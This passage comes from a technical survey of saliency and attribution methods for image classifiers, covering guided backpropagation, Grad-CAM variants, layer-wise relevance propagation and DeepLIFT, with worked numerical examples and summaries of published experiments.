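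To see which layers do this, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. The map lost more of the image with each additional trained convolutional layer. Loading the trained weights of the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference, although these layers turn the detected features into a choice of class. When they instead randomised a single layer of the trained network, randomising the first convolutional layer changed the map most and made it blurry.

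In two further tests, Nie and colleagues directly examined whether the maps depend on the class. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they chose two logits at random and measured the distance between the maps for those logits. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both the random and the trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly until the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

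Their explanation for the trained network is less rigorous than the theorem. They argue that all units in the first fully connected layer have nearly the same guided map, so any positive combination of these maps looks the same too. Their evidence is that two of these units have similar weight histograms, which doesn't show that the same connections are strong in both. The class tests are better evidence, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, also concludes that guided backpropagation doesn't distinguish between classes. Guided Grad-CAM is meant to fix this by multiplying the guided map by a class-specific one.

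### The input-alignment account

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend the explanation to several methods, including some forms of LRP. They define alignment as the cosine similarity between the map and the input, which is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

Guided backpropagation increases alignment with the input one layer at a time. In a layer without biases, the sum of each input value times the signal passed down to it equals the sum of each unit's activation times the signal that reaches the unit. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so deleting the negative signals can raise this total but never lower it. In the example network, the inner units have activations of 3 and 1 and receive signals of 1 and −1, so the total is 2. Deleting the −1 raises it to 3. The alignment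 with the input (3, 1) is 0.45 for the gradient, 0.80 for integrated gradients and 0.95 for guided backpropagation, even though the guided backpropagation map no longer shows the effect of x2.

Zheng and colleagues prove the image-recovery result for any random weights that favour no direction, not just Gaussian ones. Their second theorem, for deeper networks, shows that if a layer's weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a signal aligned with the layer's activations produces a map at least as well aligned with the input as a random signal would. Alignment in the upper layers therefore helps alignment in the layers below. On VGG-16, alignment rose as they applied the guided rule to more layers, starting from the top. It rose less in the trained network, whose weights fit the theorem's conditions less well.

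The account also predicts when a map will change. Replacing the top layers' weights with random values leaves the alignment intact, which is why guided maps do badly in tests that randomise the network. But when Zheng and colleagues set most of the top layers' weights to zero, much of the map's content disappeared, so the map depends on those layers to some extent.

Zheng and colleagues think a guided map shows which input information the network uses, though not how much each pixel counts. They disagree with Nie and colleagues, who had concluded that guided maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decision. Zheng and colleagues tested their view by rescaling guided maps to the normal range of pixel values and feeding them back into a ResNet18 classifier with 92.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared the evidence for the class in the last layer with the evidence from the original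 image. The results fell into two groups, one in which the map alone gave similar evidence and one in which the evidence changed greatly. The network classified the original images in the first group correctly more often than those in the second.

They repeated the test with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to force a chosen prediction. The guided maps highlighted the triggers. For two types of attack, the map alone reproduced the evidence for the attacker's class, but for two others the trigger worked only together with the rest of the image.

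These results show that a trained network's guided map keeps some of what the network detects, but not that the map measures contributions. A network may also recognise a map simply because it resembles the photograph. Feeding in an edge-filtered copy of each image would help to rule this out. Even on Zheng and colleagues' reading, a negative score doesn't mean a pixel counts against the class. When they masked pixels instead of feeding in the map, the link with accuracy was stronger if they kept the pixels with large negative scores.

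### When the method equals the gradient

Guided backpropagation gives the ordinary gradient whenever no negative signal reaches an active ReLU. In the example network this happens at (3, −1), where ReLU(x2) is inactive and both methods give (1, 0). It happens at every input if a network has no ReLUs, or if all weights above its first layer of ReLUs are zero or positive. Trained classifiers normally have many negative weights, so the two maps will probably differ. Computing the ordinary gradient to see how much they differ takes one more backward pass.

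For guided backpropagation to match integrated gradients, the user must also multiply its scores by the input, and the gradient must stay constant along the path from a baseline of zero, as it does in networks without biases. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) meets all these conditions. At (3, 1), its output is 3, and guided backpropagation × input and integrated gradients both give (3, 0).

### Networks without ReLUs

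The guided rule depends on a unit being either on or off. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, use smooth functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *DAVE* (2026) describes GELU and the similar Swish function as smooth gates, and several rules for such a gate reduce to guided backpropagation when the gate is a ReLU. Suppose a signal of 1 reaches a GELU whose input was −1:

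- Blocking the signal because the input was negative gives 0.
- Multiplying the signal by the function's derivative gives −0.08.
- Multiplying it by the gate's value gives 0.16.

The original definition gives no reason to prefer one of these, so guided backpropagation has no standard form in such networks. Software that changes only the ReLUs returns the ordinary gradient for a network without ReLUs, even if the user requested a guided map.

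*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more general rule, RectGrad, which passes a signal only if the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold. In a ReLU network with a threshold of zero, RectGrad gives guided backpropagation × input with the negative scores removed. The paper says the rule works with any activation function. But a GELU's activation can be negative, and multiplying it by a negative signal gives a positive product, so RectGrad can pass negative signals, which guided backpropagation was designed to block.

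*DEX-AR* (2026) applies a related idea to models that process both images and text. It sets negative gradients to zero at the attention maps, the weights that control how much the model uses each part of the image. In LLaVA, this raised the heatmap's overlap with the labelled region from 24.54% to 33.05%, but in two other models the gain was 2 percentage points or less. A method that discards negative evidence can score well on this measure without being faithful to the model.

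## Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) to show which regions of an image count toward a chosen output. Its map is blurry but depends on the class, whereas guided backpropagation gives a sharp map that hardly changes with the class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on class activation maps and describes gradient-based methods like Grad-CAM as the reference point for most research in the area.

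### From gradients to a heatmap

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass:

1. Run the network on the image and choose a class. Let y be its logit.
2. Start a backward pass at y and stop at the last convolutional layer. This gives the derivative of y with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer.
3. Average the derivatives over each feature map. If Aₖ is the feature map of channel k and has Z cells, its weight is αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
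4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell, which gives the map M(i, j) = Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j).
5. Apply a ReLU to every cell.
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. Most software also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

In VGG-16, the Grad-CAM map has 14 × 14 cells for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because fully connected layers discard information about position, while earlier convolutional layers respond only to simple local patterns. Their maps got steadily worse at locating objects as they moved to earlier layers.

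Grad-CAM applies a ReLU to its map because negative cells probably belong to other objects. In a test of how well the map locates a labelled object, leaving out the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Using the guided rule in the backward pass lowered the error slightly, to 59.14%, but the maps distinguished less well between classes.

The rescaling in the last step gives even weak evidence full brightness. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a bright region doesn't show that the class got a high score.

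### Multiplying by the guided map

Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed in the same paper, enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Grad-CAM locates the region relevant to the class, and guided backpropagation adds fine detail within it. For example, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat but doesn't show why the network predicted that kind of cat, while the product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes.

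The product is nonzero at a pixel only if both maps are, so it omits anything missing from either map, including the negative effects that guided backpropagation removes. The stripes come from the guided backpropagation map and are weak evidence that the network relied on them, since an edge detector would also have drawn them. The products also don't measure contributions, so their sum has no particular meaning.

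### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects in ImageNet photographs. They kept the parts of the map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. An answer counted as correct only if both the label and the box were right. For VGG-16's top prediction, the localization error was 56.51% with Grad-CAM and 61.12% with the plain gradient. Class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method that works only if the network averages its last feature maps, had an error of 57.20%. CAM required them to alter and retrain VGG-16, which raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. But with five predictions per image, CAM located objects slightly better than Grad-CAM.

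In the first human study, 43 online workers saw heatmaps made for one of the two kinds of object in an image and were asked which object each heatmap showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so guided Grad-CAM helped, but the workers still often chose the wrong object.

In the second study, on trust, another 54 workers saw heatmaps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, a less accurate network, for images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was present with guided backpropagation alone. The study shows that people can pick the better of two networks from their heatmaps, but not that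 the heatmaps are correct.

A case study gives better evidence that the maps are useful, because it tested a hypothesis suggested by the maps without relying on them. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using images from a search engine. The network classified only 82% of a more balanced test set correctly, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

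### When Grad-CAM is exact

For one common type of network, Grad-CAM before its ReLU is the same as integrated gradients at the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients can treat the feature maps as inputs and ignore everything below them. Suppose the network averages each feature map and passes the averages to a single linear layer:

y = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

1. The derivative of y with respect to any cell of Aₖ is wₖ/Z, whatever its position.
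2. The average of these equal derivatives is the same number, so αₖ = wₖ/Z.
3. The Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is therefore M(i, j) = Σₖ (wₖ/Z) × Aₖ(i, j).
4. For integrated gradients, let the baseline be a set of feature maps filled with zeros. At position t on the path, the feature maps are t × Aₖ. The derivative is wₖ/Z everywhere on the path, so each cell scores Aₖ(i, j) × wₖ/Z.
5. Adding these scores over the channels gives M(i, j) again.
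6. Adding M(i, j) over all cells gives y − b, the logit minus its bias.

For example, suppose a single 2 × 2 feature map has 2 at the top left, 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. With a weight of 1 and no bias, the logit is the map's average, 1. Each active cell gets a score of 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and the two scores sum to 1.

Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way. For these networks, CAM and Grad-CAM also give the same picture, because the factor 1/Z disappears in the rescaling. To get the correct total, one has to keep that factor and leave out the final ReLU. If some cells of M are negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, which makes the total larger than y − b.

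The match also applies only at that layer. In *RSI-Grad-CAM*, Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) ask which activations could represent a missing feature in a hidden layer. Zeros are convenient, but a black image usually produces nonzero activations because of the biases in the layers below.

Lucas and colleagues also note that integrated gradients loses implementation invariance for the network as a whole when someone applies it to a hidden layer. The two equivalent networks from earlier, f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), show how. Treat the two inner ReLUs of each network as feature maps with one cell each. At the input (3, 1):

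| Network | Activations | Integrated gradients at the layer, from zero | Sum | Grad-CAM before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 and 1 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| g | 2 and 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Integrated gradients gives the correct total for both networks but divides it differently in each. Grad-CAM gives the wrong value for f, whose output is 1, because the derivative changes from 0 to its final value halfway along the path. Averaging over positions can't be the cause, because each map has only one cell.

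Grad-CAM therefore matches integrated gradients at the layer if the derivative is the same in every cell of a channel and stays constant along the path. Average pooling followed by a linear layer meets both conditions. VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers after its convolutional part, generally meets neither.

### Averaging mixes up positions

Now suppose a linear layer gives each cell of the 2 × 2 feature map its own weight: 1 at the top left, −0.5 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The top left cell contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the logit and the bottom right cell contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1, so the logit is 1.

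Grad-CAM first averages the four derivatives, which gives (1 + 0 + 0 − 0.5)/4 = 0.125. It then multiplies both active cells by this average, so each gets 0.25. The map shows the two regions as equally important, although one of them lowers the score. The ReLU can't correct this because neither value is negative.

Draelos and Carin avoid the problem in HiResCAM by multiplying before they combine anything:

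M(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

For the example, this gives the correct scores, 2 and −1. The method is gradient × input with the feature maps as the input, summed over the channels. If a single linear layer follows the feature maps, each cell's score is exactly the amount it adds to the logit.

Draelos and Carin give no guarantee for other networks. However, Hesse and colleagues' argument about networks without biases also applies from a hidden layer upward. If the layers above the feature maps scale their output with their input, apart from a constant added at the end, HiResCAM equals integrated gradients at that layer from a zero baseline. The prostate cancer classifier in *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues, 2025) meets this condition. It passes only the largest value of each feature map to a linear layer, so Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't cover it. The scores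 still sum to the logit minus the bias, but all of each channel's credit goes to its largest cell, even if another cell is almost as large.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed how much the averaging matters in a full-size network. They trained a version of VGG-16 whose first fully connected layer ignores the lower 9 of the 14 rows of every feature map, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output. The network still had the right label among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.4% when the layer used every row.

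They then made 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. They divided each heatmap's strength in the invisible part by its strength over the whole image, measuring strength as the square root of the sum of squared values. The ratio averaged about 22% for Grad-CAM and exactly 0 for HiResCAM. Integrated gradients at the pixels would also give 0, as sensitivity (b) requires.

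Draelos and Carin measured the effect in ordinary use, with two networks that end in a single linear layer. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the exact contributions for all 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM's error was necessarily 0, because the exact contributions were calculated with its formula. Yet Grad-CAM matched the objects' outlines slightly better. On a ResNet-34 variant, its average overlap with the labelled object was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. For most kinds of object, online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger, smoother and more focused on the object.

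Grad-CAM can therefore look better because it is less accurate. If a classifier recognises a dog by its face alone, a map that spreads over the whole body fits the dog's outline better than the correct map, which covers only the face. For this reason, Draelos and Carin reject overlap with the object as a test of an explanation. The same objection applies to the localization results in the original Grad-CAM paper.

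### What enlarging the map assumes

Even a correct score for a cell doesn't identify which pixels the evidence came from. Enlarging the map places each cell's score at the corresponding position in the image, which in VGG-16 is a square of 16 × 16 pixels, plus some blending at the edges. But the cell's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect its value, is 196 × 196 pixels, counting back through VGG-16's layers.

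The enlargement therefore assumes that a cell mainly describes the pixels at its own position. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that nothing guarantees this in a classifier. Networks that label every pixel learn to keep information in place because their training rewards it, whereas a classifier's training rewards only the right label for the whole image.

The resulting error can be large. In the masked VGG-16, HiResCAM correctly gave zero to the lower 9 rows of cells, but after enlargement the zeros covered 61% of the image, although only 24% was invisible to the network. More than a third of the image appeared blank even though it could affect the output through the receptive fields of higher cells.

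*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) addresses this problem by replacing bilinear interpolation with a wide, bell-shaped spread around each cell, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than those near its edge. This more accurately shows where the evidence could have come from, but only a method that continues down to the pixels can show which of them mattered in a particular image.

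Enlarging the map from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 also multiplies its sum by about 256, so the pixel values have to be divided by that factor if they should add up to the logit minus its bias.

### Adding a path

Grad-CAM uses the derivatives at the actual image, so saturation can make its weights too small. In *Integrated Grad-CAM*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021) try to solve this by brightening the image gradually from black and making a map at each step. For each map, they sum the derivatives over each channel, multiply the sum by the channel's change in activation from the black image, add the channels together and apply a ReLU. They then average the maps over the path.

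This is not the same as integrated gradients at the layer. A path integral multiplies each slope by the next small step, whereas Integrated Grad-CAM multiplies it by the whole distance covered so far. Slopes near the start of the path therefore count for too little. Suppose a feature map with one cell A rises evenly from 0 to 2:

| Output | Change in output | Grad-CAM | Integrated Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients at the layer |
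|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − A) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Integrated Grad-CAM detects the saturated contribution that Grad-CAM misses, but gives it half as much credit as an equal contribution that didn't saturate.

Lucas and colleagues' RSI-Grad-CAM computes a proper path integral for each cell, then averages the results over the channel and multiplies the feature map by that average. In the 2 × 2 example, the contributions of 2 and −1 average to 0.25 over the four cells, so both active cells get 0.5. Integrated Grad-CAM also gives the two cells equal scores if they grow at the same rate. Integrating along a path can't fix the error in this example, because the network is linear and the error comes from the averaging.

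Applying integrated gradients directly to the layer, as Lucas and colleagues describe, gives a complete map. The path is a straight line from the baseline's activations to the image's, and each step runs only the part of the network above the layer. For the 2 × 2 example with a zero baseline, the scores are 2 and −1.

The measured gains from Integrated Grad-CAM are small. Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with labelled objects. On VGG-16, the share of the heatmap inside the object rose from 55.44% with Grad-CAM to 55.94%. When they kept only the highest-scoring 15% of pixels, the network's confidence fell by 47.96% on average, compared with 49.47% for Grad-CAM. Results on ResNet-50 improved by similar amounts. The largest gain was on VGG-16, where the share of top-scoring pixels inside the object rose from 51.7% to 55.6%. With 20 steps, the method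 took 54.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

*Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the black image with baselines drawn from a set of reference images, as expected gradients does. It also smooths the result by adding noise to the inputs. The averaged derivatives become channel weights, so the method still gives every cell in a channel the same weight.

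In a test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the highest-scoring parts of each image were added first, and the score measured how quickly the network's confidence rose. On a scale from 0 to 1, Expected Grad-CAM scored 0.65 to Grad-CAM's 0.60 on VGG-16, 0.52 to 0.50 on AlexNet and 0.87 to 0.86 on ResNet-50. Integrated Grad-CAM scored at most 0.01 above Grad-CAM on any of the three networks. In a separate speed test, Expected Grad-CAM took about 19 times as long as Grad-CAM.

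The improvement was clearer for infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict how the output changes when the input does. On VGG-16, it fell from 8.12 with Grad-CAM to 4.99 with Expected Grad-CAM. HiResCAM reached 5.73 without using a path, while Integrated Grad-CAM was worse than Grad-CAM, at 8.92. On this test, multiplying before averaging accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement, with the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM.

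## Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP works backward from the output to the input, whereas Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer and interpolates from the feature map to pixels. LRP starts with the value of the chosen output and divides it among the units that produced it, one layer at a time. Each unit's portion is its relevance. The method needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

### What conservation requires

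Bach and colleagues keep the total relevance the same in every layer through a local condition: a unit must pass on all the relevance it receives. If Rᵢ←ⱼ is the amount that goes from unit j down to unit i, then

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ and Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

The condition allows many ways of dividing the relevance, some of them useless. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing it in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. In the example network f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (3, 1), the outer unit receives 3 from x1 and −1 from x2. With the bias left out, this rule gives x1 a score of 0.75 and x2 a score of 0.25. The scores sum to the output of 1, but x2 gets a positive score even though it lowers the output.

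### The ε, αβ and γ rules

The usual rules start from zᵢⱼ, the activation of unit i times its weight to unit j. Summing zᵢⱼ over i and adding the bias bⱼ gives zⱼ, the total input to unit j.

The ε rule divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ

The small number ε has the same sign as zⱼ and keeps the scores from growing without limit when zⱼ is close to 0. In f, the contributions to the outer unit are 3, −1 and, from the bias, −1. They total 1, so with a negligible ε the scores are 3 for x1, −1 for x2 and −1 for the bias. The three scores sum to 1, but the scores for the two inputs sum to 2. Bach and colleagues show that, in general, a unit's inputs together receive Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and the bias receives the rest, which can be positive or negative.

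A larger ε also absorbs relevance. With ε = 1, the scores on f are 1.5 and −0.5. These match the integrated gradients scores only because adding 1 to the denominator happens to cancel the bias of −1.

The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions, including the bias if it is positive. The terms with a minus sign are the negative counterparts. Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of this one. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule is called α1β0 and assigns no relevance to inputs with negative contributions. Its scores on f are (1, 0).

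The γ rule favours positive contributions without removing the negative ones. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write it as

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

If the sum in the denominator includes the bias, the γ-rule's scores on f are (3 + 3γ)/(1 + 3γ) for x1 and −1/(1 + 3γ) for x2. These equal (3, −1) for γ = 0, (1.5, −0.25) for γ = 1 and about (1.06, −0.03) for γ = 10. As γ grows, the γ-rule approaches the α1β0 rule.

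All these rules cover the weighted sums. At the activation function itself, LRP usually passes the relevance through unchanged.

### Noisy gradients and the choice of rule by depth

LRP's advocates argue that gradients in deep networks are too noisy to explain a prediction. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues attribute this noise to gradient shattering, in which the derivative varies erratically between similar inputs. Gradient × input treats the whole network as linear and so is affected by the noise, whereas LRP decomposes the prediction one layer at a time. In their experiments, averaging gradients didn't solve the problem for large transformers, the networks behind most language models. Neither integrated gradients nor SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did well.

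This argument supports the γ and αβ rules, but not the ε rule, which reproduces gradient × input in a ReLU network. Practitioners therefore often combine rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε rule, with ε = 1, in the fully connected classification layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Near the output, negative weights help distinguish the classes, so a rule that keeps them makes the map more class-specific. In layers closer to the input, repeated multiplication by signed shares can produce large positive and negative scores that almost cancel, and a rule that favours positive contributions limits this.

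The drawback is that the scores depend on the choice of rules as well as on the network. In the example network, α1β0 removes the negative effect of x2 from the scores even though there is no noise to suppress.

### Why the ε rule gives gradient × input

Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence by working backward from the output. Assume that ε is negligible and that biases receive their share of the relevance. Let φ be the activation function, so unit j outputs xⱼ = φ(zⱼ), and let wᵢⱼ be the weight from unit i to unit j.

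1. Suppose that in some layer every unit's relevance has the form Rⱼ = xⱼ × Dⱼ. This holds at the output, where the relevance equals the output and D is 1.
2. The ε rule gives unit i in the layer below a relevance of Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) × xⱼDⱼ.
3. Taking out xᵢ and replacing xⱼ with φ(zⱼ) gives Rᵢ = xᵢ × Dᵢ, where Dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (φ(zⱼ)/zⱼ) × Dⱼ. The form therefore holds in every layer.
4. This formula for Dᵢ is the chain rule with φ(zⱼ)/zⱼ in place of the derivative of φ.
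5. For a ReLU, φ(z)/z is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative, which is exactly its derivative. Dᵢ is therefore the ordinary derivative, and the score of each input is its value times the gradient.

In a ReLU network without biases, where gradient × input equals integrated gradients from zero, ε-LRP does too.

For tanh, which passes through the origin, the ratio φ(z)/z in the proof is the average slope between 0 and z. The sigmoid doesn't pass through the origin. At z = 0.01 its output is about 0.5025, so the ratio is about 50, although the slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores with the sigmoid and with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose output at zero is also positive. The scores were concentrated on a few features.

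### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, is the closest one-pass approximation to integrated gradients. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with its average slope between the baseline and the input:

1. Run the network on the baseline and on the input, and record the value z′ⱼ or zⱼ that enters each nonlinearity.
2. Do a backward pass from the chosen output, but at each nonlinearity multiply by (φ(zⱼ) − φ(z′ⱼ)) / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) instead of the derivative.
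3. Multiply the result for feature i by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its average slope is 1/2. The two minus signs cancel, so DeepLIFT gives x a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1. Gradient × input and ε-LRP both miss this contribution because the function is saturated at x = 2.

DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients exactly if the network has only one layer of nonlinearities, with linear layers below and above it. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, the value entering each nonlinearity changes at a constant rate, so the nonlinearity's average slope along the path is its change in output divided by its change in input. DeepLIFT uses this same ratio as its factor. Because the weights are constant, multiplying each average slope by the weights before and after it and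 summing over the nonlinearities gives the average gradient. Both methods then multiply this by the input's difference from the baseline.

With more layers, the derivative contains products of slopes, and the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. On f, both methods still give (1.5, −0.5), because only the outer ReLU's slope changes along the path. The equivalent network g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) has two ReLUs whose slopes change. DeepLIFT gives the inner one an average slope of 2/3 and the outer one an average slope of 1, so x1 scores 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2. But the two ReLUs are active together only on the second half of the path, so the average derivative is 1/2 and integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

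DeepLIFT's scores sum to the change in output as long as the network doesn't multiply computed values together. Many recurrent networks do, because they contain gates, which multiply one unit's output by another's. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2) to show that DeepLIFT then loses completeness. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the factors are 2 and 1, so the output is 2. The average slope of the first ReLU is 2/3, so x1 scores 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2, and x2 scores 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. The total is 4, twice the change in output. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2.

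### All the methods on two equivalent networks

The table shows every method's result at (3, 1), where both networks output 1. Biases receive their share of the relevance except where noted.

| Method | Scores on f | Sum on f | Scores on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | 2 | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) |
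| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Grad-CAM at the inner ReLUs, before its own ReLU | 2 for the only cell | 2 | 1 for the only cell |
| ε-LRP | (3, −1) | 2 | (3, −1) |
| ε-LRP, biases left out | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | (2, −1) |
| γ-LRP, γ = 1 | (1.5, −0.25) | 1.25 | (1.6, −0.33) |
| αβ-LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| αβ-LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 | (4, −1) |
| DeepLIFT from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | (2, −1) |

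Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT break implementation invariance, because the chain rule doesn't hold when average slopes over finite steps replace derivatives. The table shows this for DeepLIFT, the γ rule, α2β1, and the ε rule without biases. But the objection doesn't apply to the ordinary ε rule, which reproduces gradient × input and so gives the same scores to f and g, and to any two equivalent ReLU networks wherever the gradient exists.

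The ε rule therefore has the same failures as gradient × input, including the wrong total on f. Leaving out the biases corrects this total, but the scores then depend on where the programmer put the constant.

The α1β0 rule gives the same attributions for f and g, but not for every pair of equivalent functions. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x − ReLU(x − 1) are equivalent, and both output 0.5 at x = 0.5. The rule gives x a score of 0 in the first function, where all the relevance goes to the bias of 1, and a score of 0.5 in the second.

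### The Sensitivity-n test

Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n to compare the methods on larger networks. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their scores sum to the change in output when all n are set to zero. If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion, which removes features one at a time, satisfies it for n = 1 by definition.

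None of the methods Ancona and colleagues compared can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear. In a nonlinear model, removing two features together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, and one score per feature can't represent both. Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came to satisfying the property. For each n, up to about 80% of the features, they removed 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output. They averaged this correlation over a thousand inputs per dataset. The models included digit classifiers with four activation functions, the image classifier Inception V3 and two networks that classified film reviews.

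Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT behaved almost identically on most of the models, which supports using DeepLIFT as a substitute that needs less computation. They differed on an LSTM, a recurrent network with multiplicative gates. Occlusion did best for small sets of features but became less accurate as the sets grew. A shallow network for film reviews was so close to linear that all the methods agreed. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a contribution wrong.

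One of their examples shows why a map's appearance is a poor guide. For a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the hole in the middle, which looks sensible, while occlusion's map was more scattered. But removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster until about 20 pixels had been removed, after which integrated gradients did better. Integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels than occlusion, which measures each pixel's effect separately.

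The correlation ignores scale, so the test can't show whether scores have the right size. For example, gradient × input gives exactly twice the scores of integrated gradients on f, but both methods would get the same result. The test also removes features by setting them to zero, which suits methods with a zero baseline.

### What Taylor expansions add

A Taylor expansion writes a function as a sum of powers and products of the features' changes from a reference point. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses such expansions to compare attribution methods. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) develops the comparison further. It separates terms that contain only one feature, which give that feature's independent effect, from terms that contain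 several, which give interaction effects.

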